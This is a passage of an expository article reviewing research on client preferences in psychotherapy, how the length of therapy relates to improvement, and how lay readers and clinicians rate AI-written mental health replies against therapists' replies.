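The panic client's therapist planned a rush-hour ride without asking her what she wanted, but most clients have preferences about their treatment. Williams, Farquharson and colleagues (2016), in *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, surveyed 14,587 people receiving therapy from the NHS in England and Wales. They found that 86% had a preference about at least one aspect of their treatment, and more than a third of those people had a preference that their service did not meet.

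Psychologists distinguish three types of client preference. Treatment preferences concern the kind of help, such as exposure therapy or tablets. Therapist preferences concern who provides it, such as a woman or someone from the client's own background. Activity preferences concern what happens in sessions, such as setting homework or talking about childhood. Preference accommodation means giving clients what they prefer on any of these.

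*Assessing Patient Preferences*, a study of a German preference questionnaire, defines preferences as "anticipatory choices", which differ from reactions during a session. In January, after hearing what exposure and tablets involve, the panic client might choose exposure because she wants to take the bus to work again. At the bus stop in March, she might want to go home. If her therapist agrees, she gets what she wants at that moment but not what she chose in January. Research on preference accommodation mostly concerns choices like the one in January, so it provides little evidence on whether therapists should follow clients' reactions on the day.

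### How researchers test preferences

Clients who get the treatment they prefer may differ from those who don't in ways that affect recovery. Researchers use three kinds of trial to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of getting the preferred treatment.

In a partially randomised preference trial, people with strong preferences get the treatment they want, and everyone else is assigned at random. This design keeps people who would otherwise refuse to take part. In a trial for young people with early signs of anorexia, the share of families refusing random assignment rose to 75% because carers wanted family-based treatment, and the researchers then let those families choose. But people who insist on a treatment may be more motivated or more severely ill than people who don't mind, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of choice. The treatment groups can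 also be very uneven. In a trial of two kinds of guided self-help for anxiety at an NHS service in northern England, so many patients chose one kind that too few received the other, according to the National Elf Service.

Researchers can instead ask everyone's preference and then assign all of them at random. Suppose they do this with exposure and relaxation training, and get these invented average improvements in panic scores:

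| | Received exposure | Received relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred exposure | 9 | 6 |
| Preferred relaxation | 6 | 5 |

Delevry and Le (2019), in *Effect of Treatment Preference in Randomized Controlled Trials*, give a formula for the benefit of getting one's preference. It adds the two results for people who got what they wanted, subtracts the two for people who did not, and halves the answer:

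preference effect = ½ × [(9 + 5) − (6 + 6)] = 1 point

The formula gives each cell equal weight so that the advantage of a better treatment isn't mistaken for a benefit of preference. If 80% of these people had preferred exposure, comparing everyone who got their preferred treatment with everyone who did not would give 8.2 points against 6.0. That gap of 2.2 would overstate the benefit of preference, because most of the people who got their preferred treatment also got the better one.

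Another bias in this design is that people who ask for one treatment and get the other may be disappointed and try less hard, which researchers call resentful demoralisation. The preference effect may then partly reflect harm to the people who didn't get their choice.

A third kind of trial randomly assigns people either to choose their treatment or to be given one at random. This is the best test of what a clinic can do, which is to offer a choice, but its weakness is that everyone knows whether they were allowed to choose. It also gives a smaller effect, because some people without a choice get their preferred treatment by chance. If equal numbers prefer each of two treatments, half the people without a choice get the one they prefer, so the effect of offering a choice should be half the preference effect.

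Delevry and Le found almost exactly this. Across trials of this kind, for both mental and physical conditions, the preference effect was 0.27 standard deviations and the choice effect was 0.14, though both estimates are imprecise. They suggest that having a choice may itself help, but a choice effect of about this size would arise just from clients receiving the treatment they wanted.

### Clients stay longer, but may not improve much more

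*The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients whose preferences were met had better outcomes (d = 0.28) and were less likely to drop out. The odds ratio for dropout was 1.79, so if 20 of every 100 clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31 of every 100 others would. The type of preference made no detectable difference.

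A d of 0.28 converts to a correlation of 0.14, about half the correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

*Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (Windle, Tee and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 articles covering 5,294 people, and included only randomised trials of adults with a diagnosis. Clients who received their preferred treatment had 0.62 times the risk of dropping out (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.80). If 31 of every 100 clients would otherwise have dropped out, about 19 would do so with their preferred treatment, which is close to the 2018 result. These clients also reported a better alliance (d = 0.48). But the paper found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, overall outcome, remission or satisfaction.

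The table adds three other reviews. They share many of the same trials, so they are not independent evidence.

| Review | Evidence on outcome | Effect on outcome (d) | Staying in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | 53 studies | 0.28 | Odds ratio for dropout without preference, 1.79 |
| Delevry and Le | 9 mental health trials | 0.23 | Not pooled |
| Windle and colleagues | 29 articles, split by outcome | Not significant | Risk ratio for dropout with preference, 0.62 |
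| *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence* (2024) | 23 trials, anxiety and depression | 0.06 (not significant) | Odds ratio for adherence with preference, 1.55 |
| Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes across depression* | 18 studies, depression | 0.17 | Odds ratio for dropout without preference, 1.46 |

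Swift and colleagues found an effect on outcome, but Windle and colleagues did not. Johnson and colleagues think the likely reason is that earlier reviews mixed different trial designs. This is plausible, because Swift and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on the trial design and on what researchers measured and when. Windle and colleagues also analysed seven outcomes separately, so fewer studies contributed to each, and a small effect would be easier to miss.

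Diagnosis is a less convincing explanation. Swift and colleagues found larger effects for depression and anxiety than for psychosis or substance use, but the 2024 review covered only depression and anxiety and still found almost no effect on outcome.

Johnson and colleagues excluded partially randomised trials, but their result for depression may still be a little high because they could not extract usable data from four other depression studies. Three of those, including one with 1,602 patients, found no benefit. Of seven depression trials that compared choice with no choice, three found a benefit. Three trials that made the same comparison measured anxiety, and none found a benefit. Only 20% of the studies in the review met the team's standard for high quality.

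A true effect of about 0.1 would fall within the confidence intervals of both the 2024 and 2025 reviews. With an effect of that size, the average client who got the treatment she preferred would do better than about 54% of those who did not.

Lower dropout could produce an effect of that size by itself. Suppose clients who finish treatment improve by 8 points and those who leave early improve by 3. If accommodating preferences cuts dropout from 31% to 20%, the average improvement rises by about half a point. With a standard deviation of 6 points, that is a d of 0.09. Researchers who measured only the clients who finished would miss this benefit. The calculation assumes that leaving early causes the whole 5-point difference, but some clients may leave because treatment was not working.

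In the 2024 review, clients who got their preference were more satisfied (d = 0.33) but did not improve significantly more. The satisfaction result came from only six studies, and Windle and colleagues did not find this difference between satisfaction and improvement. If the difference is real, a clinic could raise its satisfaction scores by offering more choice without much changing how many clients recover.

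### Preferences about what happens in sessions

Most of these trials offered a choice between whole treatments, such as therapy or medication. A therapist more often has to decide whether to give advice, set homework or challenge what the client says.

*Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* (Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues, 2021) studied such preferences among 470 clients at a low-cost British clinic. Before treatment, clients completed an 18-item questionnaire about how they wanted their therapist to work. The clinic then gave each client a trainee in one of five approaches, mainly according to who was free. Experienced supervisors judged which preferences each approach suited, and the researchers calculated how far each client's treatment was from their preferences.

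Clients whose therapist's approach matched their preferences did not improve more than other clients on any of six measures, and did not report a better alliance. Several limits weaken this as evidence against matching. The supervisors rated each approach in general, and the researchers did not observe sessions, so the study could not show whether a therapist had adapted to the client. The trainees could read their clients' answers, and some may have done so. All five approaches were broadly humanistic, which left little room for a bad match. The researchers also had no data on dropout.

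Clients' preferences did predict how much they improved. Those who wanted to be challenged improved more than those who wanted warm support on four of the six measures. For example, for two clients who both start with a score of 13 on a depression questionnaire, Cooper and colleagues' model predicts that the one who strongly prefers challenge will improve by 7.9 points by session 20, and the one who strongly prefers support by 4.3.

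Those two clients are unusual, since they score −10 and 10 on a preference scale with an average of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The predicted gap between clients one standard deviation above the average and clients one below it is about 1.7 points. The scale was also not very reliable.

The study doesn't show that therapists should challenge clients who ask for support, because nobody assigned clients to receive more challenge or more support. Clients who want a challenge may be readier to change, or may have more specific problems that are easier to solve. Cooper and colleagues advise therapists to treat a strong wish for support as a possible warning sign and to talk to the client about it.

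*Exploring the matching effect* (Jacobsen, Falkenström and colleagues, 2025) followed 366 clients of 50 therapists and compared each client with themselves over time. According to Simply Psychology's *Session-by-session preference matching strengthens the therapeutic alliance*, the clients, who were in Denmark, rated 25 possible activities before therapy began and reported at sessions 4, 7 and 10 how much of each they had received. They rated the alliance after every session and their symptoms every week.

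Clients generally wanted more of these activities than they got. They tended to report a stronger alliance when their therapist moved closer to what they had asked for, for every type of activity and in most sessions. The effects on symptoms were inconsistent. Early in therapy, more emotional expression than the client wanted predicted slightly worse symptoms, while extra practical support later in therapy predicted improvement.

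The researchers did not find a full chain in which better matching strengthened the alliance and the stronger alliance then reduced symptoms. This would be hard to detect, because even in Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues' much larger analysis, a better alliance predicted only slightly fewer symptoms at the next session. Jacobsen's team also asked about preferences only once. If the panic client had asked for emotional discussion in January but wanted practical help by March, the team would have counted a therapist who adapted to the change as moving away from her preference.

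### When a client would rather avoid an effective treatment

These findings support the view that clients' judgements are a good guide, at least to which treatment they will stay in. They are much weaker evidence on whether clients can recognise a treatment that doesn't work, because researchers had mostly limited the options to treatments with some evidence behind them. Of the 30 studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, 13 offered a choice between antidepressants and psychotherapy, and 11 offered a choice between psychotherapies or parts of one. The findings therefore don't show that the Melbourne mothers, who found debriefing helpful, could have told that it would not prevent depression.

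Even when the preference effect is positive, a client can do better with a treatment she doesn't prefer. In the invented trial above, people who preferred relaxation improved by 5 points with relaxation and by 6 with exposure. Getting their preference helped, but less than getting the better treatment. The real figures suggest that this could happen, since even the highest estimate for preference, 0.28, is half the 0.56 advantage that cognitive behavioural treatments for anxiety have over placebo. A client who prefers something no better than a placebo would probably still do better with the effective treatment, if she stayed in it.

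The most relevant trial is a 2016 study of obsessive-compulsive disorder by Wheaton and colleagues, described by Johnson and colleagues. It added either exposure therapy or an antipsychotic drug to the treatment of 80 people who were taking antidepressants. People who received exposure did about equally well whether or not they had preferred it, while the drug helped people more if they had wanted it. Delevry and Le report a similar pattern in a trial for post-traumatic stress disorder, where getting the preferred treatment had a significant benefit for the antidepressant sertraline but not for exposure. In a depression trial, by contrast, getting the preferred treatment helped people who wanted psychotherapy but not those who wanted sertraline. The groups were small, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

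Outside therapy, people sometimes do worse when they choose their treatment. In a trial of 176 overweight adults, those who did not get their preferred diet lost significantly more weight over 18 months than those allowed to choose. Delevry and Le left the weight-loss trials out of their main average because the results differed so much from those of the other trials.

Everyone in the obsessive-compulsive disorder trial had agreed to accept either treatment, so someone determined to avoid exposure would probably not have enrolled. Such a client might drop out if her therapist insisted on it. Johnson and colleagues call for research on cases where a client's choice conflicts with what the clinician thinks she needs. If the client with panic asks for relaxation instead of bus rides, her therapist has good reason to explain what exposure offers before agreeing, but little evidence about what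 to do if she still refuses exposure.

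## Do clients stop therapy at the right time?

The panic client can also refuse exposure without discussing it, by not coming back. She might instead stop because she now rides the bus to work every day and no longer needs help. In either case, the clinic's attendance record could show six sessions and then no more.

Researchers have two main models of how the length of therapy relates to improvement. In the *dose-response* model, sessions work like doses of a medicine, and each one adds less than the one before. In the *good-enough level* model, clients improve at different speeds and leave when they have improved enough to be content. If the second model is right, a client's decision to stop is a kind of rating, made after weeks of experiencing the results.

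### Each session adds less

The psychologist Kenneth Howard and his colleagues proposed the dose-response model in 1986, using data on 2,431 clients from 15 studies. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) gives the main estimates. 30% of clients had measurably improved after two sessions, 41% after four, 53% after eight and 75% after 26.

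Each doubling of the number of sessions adds 11 to 13 percentage points. Sessions 3 and 4 add about 5.5 points each, but sessions 9 to 26 add only about 1.2 each. Howard and his colleagues suggested 26 sessions as a rational limit, because further sessions would bring little benefit for their cost.

Clients need more sessions to meet stricter definitions of improvement. In a 2001 study by Michael Lambert and his colleagues, it took 21 sessions for half the clients who started in the clinical range to make a clinically significant improvement, and 35 sessions for 70% of them. *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019) reviewed 26 studies and put the best length at 4 to 26 sessions, depending on the clients, the service and the questionnaire. A Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments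 (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, recommends 12 to 16 sessions for most patients, but describes the relationship between the number of sessions and improvement as still unclear.

### How the same curve can arise when nobody slows down

The psychologists Michael Barkham and William Stiles and their colleagues argued that the flattening curve might come from averaging over clients who leave at different times. Suppose three clients each need to improve by 10 points to be content. One gains 5 points a session, another 2.5 and the third 1, so they leave after 2, 4 and 10 sessions.

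| Sessions | Gains of the clients still attending | Average gain per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5, 2.5 and 1 | 2.83 |
| 3–4 | 2.5 and 1 | 1.75 |
| 5–10 | 1 | 1 |

The average falls by almost two thirds, although every client improves at a constant speed until she leaves. The share of clients who have reached their goal also rises more slowly over time. A third reach it in the first two sessions, another third in the next two, and the last third over the following six.

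A clinic that saw only the averages might conclude that later sessions achieve little and cap treatment at four. The two faster clients would lose nothing, but the slowest would have gained 4 of the 10 points she needed.

To compare the models, researchers group clients by how many sessions they attended in total. If all clients follow the same dose-response curve, those who leave after four sessions should improve at the same rate as those who stay for twelve. If clients leave once they are content, those with shorter treatments should improve faster and end up about as well as those who stayed longer.

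### Eighty-eight per cent after one session

In *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006) studied 1,868 clients of British primary care services who attended 1 to 12 sessions. Of these, 1,472 started above the clinical cut-off on a distress questionnaire. Among clients who attended one session, 88% made a reliable and clinically significant improvement, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve.

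This does not mean that one session of therapy works better than twelve, because Barkham and colleagues included only clients who had a planned ending and completed the questionnaire at both the start and the end. Someone who disliked her first session and never returned would not be in the data. If a client and therapist agree to stop after one session, the client has probably improved a lot already. Otherwise, they would have wanted to continue.

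The invented figures below show how much this selection can matter. In both rows, 20% of the clients who left without an agreed ending had improved.

| Sessions attended | Improved, planned ending | Improved, left without agreement | Improved, all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 37 of 100 |
| Twelve | 50 of 80 (about 62%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 54 of 100 |

Among clients with planned endings, the improvement rate falls with more sessions, as it did in the British study. Among all clients, it rises from 37% to 54%, because those who attend twelve sessions are less likely to drop out than those who attend fewer.

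Stulz and colleagues' data, from 6,375 clients at mostly American college counselling centres, show a real rise of this kind. The study included clients however their therapy ended, but left out those who attended fewer than three sessions. The share who made a clinically significant improvement was 32.1% after three sessions and 63.1% after 18 to 20, but was under 50% for longer treatments.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) also found different results in studies that counted only planned endings and studies that counted all endings. The pooled correlation between the number of sessions and improvement was −0.63 in three British studies of planned endings and 0.47 in two American studies of all endings. Across all five studies it was −0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.36, too wide to show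 whether longer therapy goes with better or worse results.

Bone and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the clients who dropped out. They are probably right, but the two sets of studies also came from different countries and kinds of service, and five studies are too few to separate these explanations.

The correlations also look stronger than they are because most of them compare groups. Barkham and colleagues reported −0.91 between session number and improvement, but they calculated it from the percentage of clients who improved at each number of sessions, which leaves out the large differences between individual clients. In another British study in the review, severity at the start correlated with session number at only 0.16 across clients but at 0.93 across group averages. The −0.63 is therefore not comparable with the correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

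### Do clients with shorter treatments improve faster?

The evidence on how fast clients improve is more consistent. In *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy*, Baldwin, Berkeljon and colleagues (2009) studied 4,676 patients who attended 3 to 29 sessions. Patients who had fewer sessions improved faster. Baldwin and colleagues concluded that one time limit for everybody would not meet patients' needs. In a later study of 13,664 clients, which Bone and colleagues review, the good-enough level model fitted the data better than the dose-response model for wellbeing, symptoms and everyday functioning.

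Kivlighan, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A further investigation of the good-enough level model across outcome domains*, tested the model on the same three measures among 438 clients in brief therapy. The results did not support the model, since clients with shorter treatments did not improve significantly faster on any measure. However, Bone and colleagues note that the rate of improvement on the questionnaire's overall score did vary slightly with treatment length. Clients also attended only five or six sessions on average, so treatment length varied little, which made an effect harder to detect.

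Faster improvement in shorter treatments does not by itself prove that clients leave when they are content. If everyone improved along the same flattening curve and left at random, clients who left early would still show a faster average gain per session, because they attended only during the steep part. Stulz and colleagues accounted for this by fitting a flattening curve to each group, and the curves were still steeper for clients with shorter treatments.

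But averaging does not fully explain the dose-response curve. In the same analysis, change slowed within every group, including clients who all had exactly ten sessions. Nobody in that group left before the tenth session, so departures cannot explain the slowing. *Examining childhood experiences and personality functioning as potential predictors*, a study of patients with anxiety disorders, found a similar pattern. Symptoms fell most at the very start of therapy, and the later falls were already small while about 200 patients were still being measured.

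Neither study had an untreated comparison group, so some of the fast early improvement may have been natural recovery.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression* (Barkham, Rees and colleagues, 1996) reported on 212 depressed clients randomly assigned to 8 or 16 sessions. According to Bone and colleagues, a larger share of the 8-session group than of the 16-session group had improved on a depression questionnaire by session eight. The groups showed no such difference for problems in relationships.

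These clients were assigned at random to different lengths of therapy, so the ones who improved faster had not chosen to leave early. A deadline may have led clients and therapists to start on the main problems sooner. If so, some of the link between short therapy and fast improvement in ordinary clinics may come from time limits rather than from clients' decisions to stop.

In another study in the review, of 17,490 students, the best model combined both ideas, with the number of sessions predicting change and change predicting the number of sessions. Bone and colleagues reach a similar compromise, which they call "boundaried responsive regulation". In their account, clients improve at different speeds and the length of therapy partly adjusts to this, but most who improve do so within a predictable period, usually under 20 sessions. Bone and colleagues recommend flexible lengths within that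 period.

The upper limit may reflect what services offered as much as what clients needed. Many of the British services usually offered about six sessions, and few clients in any of the studies had more than 20.

### Leaving is not the same as being content

Most of these researchers counted sessions and measured symptoms but did not ask clients whether they were content to stop. The claim that clients stop at a good-enough level is therefore an inference from the pattern of scores, and many other reasons for stopping could contribute to that pattern.

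The panic client might leave after six sessions because she is well, because the service allows only six, because her new job has different hours, or because she can't pay. She might think the therapist isn't helping, or dread next Thursday's bus ride. Even if she decides she has improved enough, she may be weighing that against the money and time more sessions would take. If evening appointments were free, she might have wanted ten sessions.

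*Is Dropout After a First Psychotherapy Visit Always a Bad Outcome?* (Simon, Imel and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence that people who leave therapy early are a mixed group. The study surveyed 2,666 members of a health plan who had just had a first therapy visit about their satisfaction, the therapeutic alliance and their improvement. About a third (906) did not return within 45 days. They were more likely than the others to report either the most favourable or the least favourable results.

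Many of the clients who left were satisfied and many were dissatisfied, so a therapist could not tell how clients felt just from the fact that they left. An average satisfaction score could also hide this split, because high and low ratings would partly cancel out. This survey did not include the views of people who didn't respond, who may have been less satisfied.

Other figures suggest that many clients leave without having improved much. *The psychotherapy dose-response effect and its implications for treatment delivery services* (Hansen, Lambert and Forman, 2002) reports that 57.6% to 67.2% of patients in clinical trials improved within an average of 12.7 sessions, but that more than 6,000 patients in ordinary care attended fewer than five sessions on average. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*, a literature review, reports that only about 20% of patients in ordinary care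 improved.

If most clients left because they had reached a good-enough level, the improvement rate should be much higher than 20%. Some may have started with mild symptoms and had little room to improve, or been content with a change too small to count as reliable. But these clients are unlikely to make up most of the other 80%.

*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* found that clients who did not complete treatment most often left after two sessions, while those who completed it most often finished after eight. Clients who attended only two sessions had typically improved by 3 points on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 10 points for those who attended 15 or 17.

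Feeling better can also lead clients to leave too early. In an exploratory analysis, Kivlighan and colleagues found that clients whose wellbeing rose quickly at the start were more likely to end treatment prematurely. Wellbeing, a general sense of being all right, can improve before symptoms or daily life do. After three reassuring sessions, the panic client might feel hopeful for the first time in months and stop therapy before she had gone near a bus. She would be satisfied with her improvement, but it might not last.

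### The objection that lasting change takes longer

Shedler and Gnaulati (2020), two psychologists in private practice, argue that most clients leave therapy well before it can change the lasting patterns in their character and relationships that usually cause their symptoms. They think such change takes a year or more. They cite a study of 30,000 clients in which nearly 40% dropped out within two sessions, 80% left before the tenth, and only 9% attended 20 or more.

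They also cite a survey of 270 experienced therapists, who described their most recent successful treatments. The median length was 52 sessions for clients with panic and 75 for those with depression. Even the cognitive behavioural therapists reported averages of 33 to 44 sessions, compared with the 8 to 16 that are common in trials.

This is weak evidence that clients need so many sessions. The therapists described only successful treatments, and nobody compared these clients with similar people who had stopped sooner. The therapists also said that the main symptoms had improved by a clinically significant amount after 16 to 20 sessions, so clients spent much of the remaining time on other goals or on symptoms that were already better.

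Shedler and Gnaulati overstate their case when they say that meaningful change begins at around six months. They base this partly on Lambert's finding that half of clients had made a clinically significant improvement by session 21, or about six months of weekly therapy. Many of those clients must have begun to change earlier.

Their strongest evidence comes from researchers at Ghent University, who interviewed clients after 16 to 20 sessions of therapy for depression. About half of those who counted as improved or recovered on a depression questionnaire said they needed more therapy. They had not reached goals such as becoming more independent or understanding and accepting themselves better.

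Many of the Ghent clients had good symptom scores but were not content, which is a serious problem for studies that treat a good score as the good-enough level. It is less of a problem for the idea that clients can judge when to stop, because these clients could say what was still missing, which their questionnaire scores did not show.

Relapse is harder for clients to predict. According to a draft guideline from the American Psychological Association, quoted by Shedler and Gnaulati, about 40% of patients who improve during treatment for depression later relapse. A client who feels well in June may therefore be wrong to expect that she will still feel well in December. But the figure does not show that staying in therapy longer would have prevented these relapses.

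### Judging a session and judging several weeks

To test directly whether clients stop at the right time, researchers could take clients who say they are ready to stop, randomly assign half to stop and offer the others eight more sessions, then compare the groups a year later. The extra sessions should make little difference if clients judge the timing well, but should leave the second group better off if clients tend to stop too soon. Researchers would also need to ask why each client wanted to stop, to separate those who felt well from those who were tired of coming.

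Until someone does this, the good-enough level model is a modest reason to trust clients' judgement of what they have gained over several weeks. Clients who improve faster tend to have shorter treatments, and those who agree with their therapist to end treatment have usually improved. The evidence does not justify assuming that every client who leaves does so at the right time, and it provides little information about ratings of single sessions.

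A client could judge her overall progress accurately even if her reaction to one session is misleading. When the panic client rates the bus ride a four, she is judging only an unpleasant hour. Six weeks later she can consider how she has slept, where she has been and what she no longer avoids. The bus ride may have contributed to all of this, even though she hated it.

Deciding to stop is also easier than judging what caused an improvement, which the Melbourne mothers had to do when they rated debriefing. The panic client only has to decide whether she is well enough to manage alone, and she can judge that correctly even if she is mistaken about what made her better.

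## How lay readers and clinicians judge AI-written support

When the panic client decides whether to stop therapy, she can look back on several weeks of her own life. People who compare an AI's support with a therapist's usually have much less evidence. In most studies, they spend a few minutes reading and rating replies to someone else's problem. Lay readers tend to prefer the AI's replies. Clinicians mostly do too, although they also notice faults that an overall score doesn't show.

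### Thirteen therapists and ChatGPT

The best-known comparison is *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and recruited 13 experts, most of whom had experience working with couples. Each expert replied to nine scenes, knowing the replies would be compared with ChatGPT's, and the experts then voted for the best of one another's replies. ChatGPT also wrote several replies to each scene, and the researchers picked the best. The prompt they gave ChatGPT described at length the five qualities that readers would score, which may have given it an advantage.

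The researchers then showed the scenes to 830 American adults. For each scene, each person saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random. They rated the reply from 1 to 7 on five statements, such as that it was caring and understanding, or that a good therapist would say it. Then they guessed who had written it.

Participants did little better than chance, recognising therapists' replies as human 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's as AI-written 51.2% of the time. Accuracy varied a lot between scenes, and for one scene 77.8% recognised the therapist's reply.

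ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists' averaged 26.1, a difference of about a third of a point per statement. The paper reports this as a large effect (d = 1.63). That seems too high, because the paper's predicted ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which would make d about 0.5.

### Reply length and beliefs about the author

ChatGPT's replies were also 1.9 times as long as the therapists'. A longer reply can mention more of the person's problem, and readers may take its length as a sign of effort. In a 2023 study, health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions empathetic, compared with 4.6% of doctors' answers. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 211 words, and the doctors' had a median of 52. These figures show that the longer answers got better ratings, but they don't establish the news site Quartz's claim that length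 was the reason.

The study by Hatch and colleagues also does not show how much of the 1.6-point difference in readers' ratings came from length, because they adjusted for length only in a side analysis, in which a computer model scored the replies. In that analysis, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy fell from a d of 0.75 to 0.25 after they adjusted for length and the number of nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech. Both figures are very imprecise because there were only 36 replies.

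Readers' beliefs about the author went with a much larger difference in ratings than the real author did:

| | Readers who thought a therapist wrote it | Readers who thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapists' replies | 28.8 | 22.7 |

These readers rated the replies before guessing who wrote them, so some may have attributed a reply to ChatGPT because they disliked it. The results therefore don't establish that people mark a reply down when they think a machine wrote it.

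*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 84 clinical psychology students rated three transcripts from real therapy and three written by ChatGPT. When the transcripts were unlabelled, the students rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic, professional and accurate. They preferred the real therapists when the labels were correct, but preferred ChatGPT's transcripts when the researchers swapped the labels so that these appeared to be human.

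The label clearly affected the ratings, although students who completed all three stages may have guessed what the researchers were testing. Most users of an AI assistant know it is an AI, so blind comparisons probably overestimate how much they would prefer its replies to a therapist's.

### What clinicians think of the replies

If lay readers preferred AI answers only for their warm tone, clinicians should prefer the therapists' answers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers' questions. It paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, which are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without knowing that an AI had written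 any of them.

Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. All 18 comparisons in the therapists' ratings favoured the AI, but only three were statistically significant under the paper's strictest correction for multiple tests. Readers found the AI answers clearer even though a standard readability formula scored them as harder to read.

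Yet 74% of participants said they would rather seek help from a human therapist (the paper gives 76% elsewhere), and nobody strongly preferred an AI. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend an LLM even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice therapists give in sessions. These answers are consistent with the ratings, since the panic client could think an AI's paragraph about panic attacks is better written than her therapist's and still want the therapist beside her on the bus.

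The AI also scored higher in a smaller study with a newer model. *Mind Companion* (2026) showed 11 professionals pairs of unlabelled replies, one from the original therapist and one from GPT-5.2. They rated overall quality at an average of 5.30 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for the therapist. Seven of the 11 had little or no knowledge of the type of therapy involved, so they may have missed technical faults.

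*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with clinicians as judges. It used 100 CounselChat questions, each with the therapist's answer that forum users had voted best, and collected answers from three models. One hundred mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations, with five people rating each answer. The professionals did not know that any of the answers came from an AI.

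| Author | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Harmful or dismissive language (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.56 | 17% |

The professionals rated Llama's answers highest for overall quality but flagged them twice as often as GPT-4's for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. The flagged advice varied widely in seriousness, from antidepressants, which GPT-4 sometimes recommended, to cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, which all three models sometimes suggested. The professionals flagged the therapists' answers slightly more often than Llama's, so these figures don't show that the models were less safe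 than the therapists on the forum.

In explaining their ratings, the professionals most often criticised Llama's low-rated answers for overgeneralising or making assumptions about the person without enough information (66.7%). They made the same criticism of 46.7% of the therapists' low-rated answers. GPT-4's low-rated answers were more often vague, impractical or impersonal. These percentages cover only low-rated answers, so they do not measure how often each fault occurred overall.

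Both of these studies took their therapists' answers from CounselChat, where therapists write informally to people they have never met, so the answers are probably a poor guide to what the same therapists would say in a session. Hatch and colleagues' 13 experts had a month to write their replies and were trying to win, which may partly explain why ChatGPT's lead over them was small.

Ten of the CounselBench professionals wrote 120 more questions designed to provoke specific faults in the models' answers. GPT-5, the newest model tested, recommended specific medication in 97% of its answers to the questions about medication, compared with 32% for GPT-4. GPT-5 was never apathetic, while GPT-4 was apathetic in 22% of its answers to the questions meant to provoke apathy. So GPT-5 was warmer than GPT-4 but not more cautious. These percentages are rough because an AI model judged which answers had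 the faults, and its judgments matched a clinician's on only 72.9% of a sample.

### Can an AI do the judging?

Clinicians are expensive, so developers often use one AI model to grade another. When Li and colleagues gave AI judges the same answers and criteria, most rated the answers higher than the professionals had. The AI judges often gave AI-written answers perfect or near-perfect scores for accuracy. Most found none of the false or harmful sentences that at least two professionals had marked.

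*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports a similar problem with an early AI judge of chatbot safety. The judge rated the chatbot's behaviour "best practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians.

AI judges do better when they only have to predict which reply clinicians would prefer. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on overall preference 70.3% of the time, while a single clinician agreed with the majority of the others 65.5% of the time. On safety, however, the AI agreed with individual clinicians less often than they agreed with each other, which suggests that clinicians' safety judgments are harder for an AI judge to learn than their overall preferences.

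Clinicians often like the same replies as lay readers, but they object to particular faults, such as recommending a drug or guessing at someone's circumstances.

### What whole conversations reveal

Readers who see only a single reply cannot detect some faults. For example, reassurance does the most harm when it is repeated, but these readers cannot tell whether an AI would keep repeating it. They also cannot tell whether it would have asked a question before giving advice.

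In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two conversations, each with five or six messages from a user. One user is caught between his girlfriend and his parents, and the other has symptoms of depression and social anxiety and becomes suicidal. Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots replied to each message, and the researchers counted what the therapists and chatbots did in their replies.

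| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
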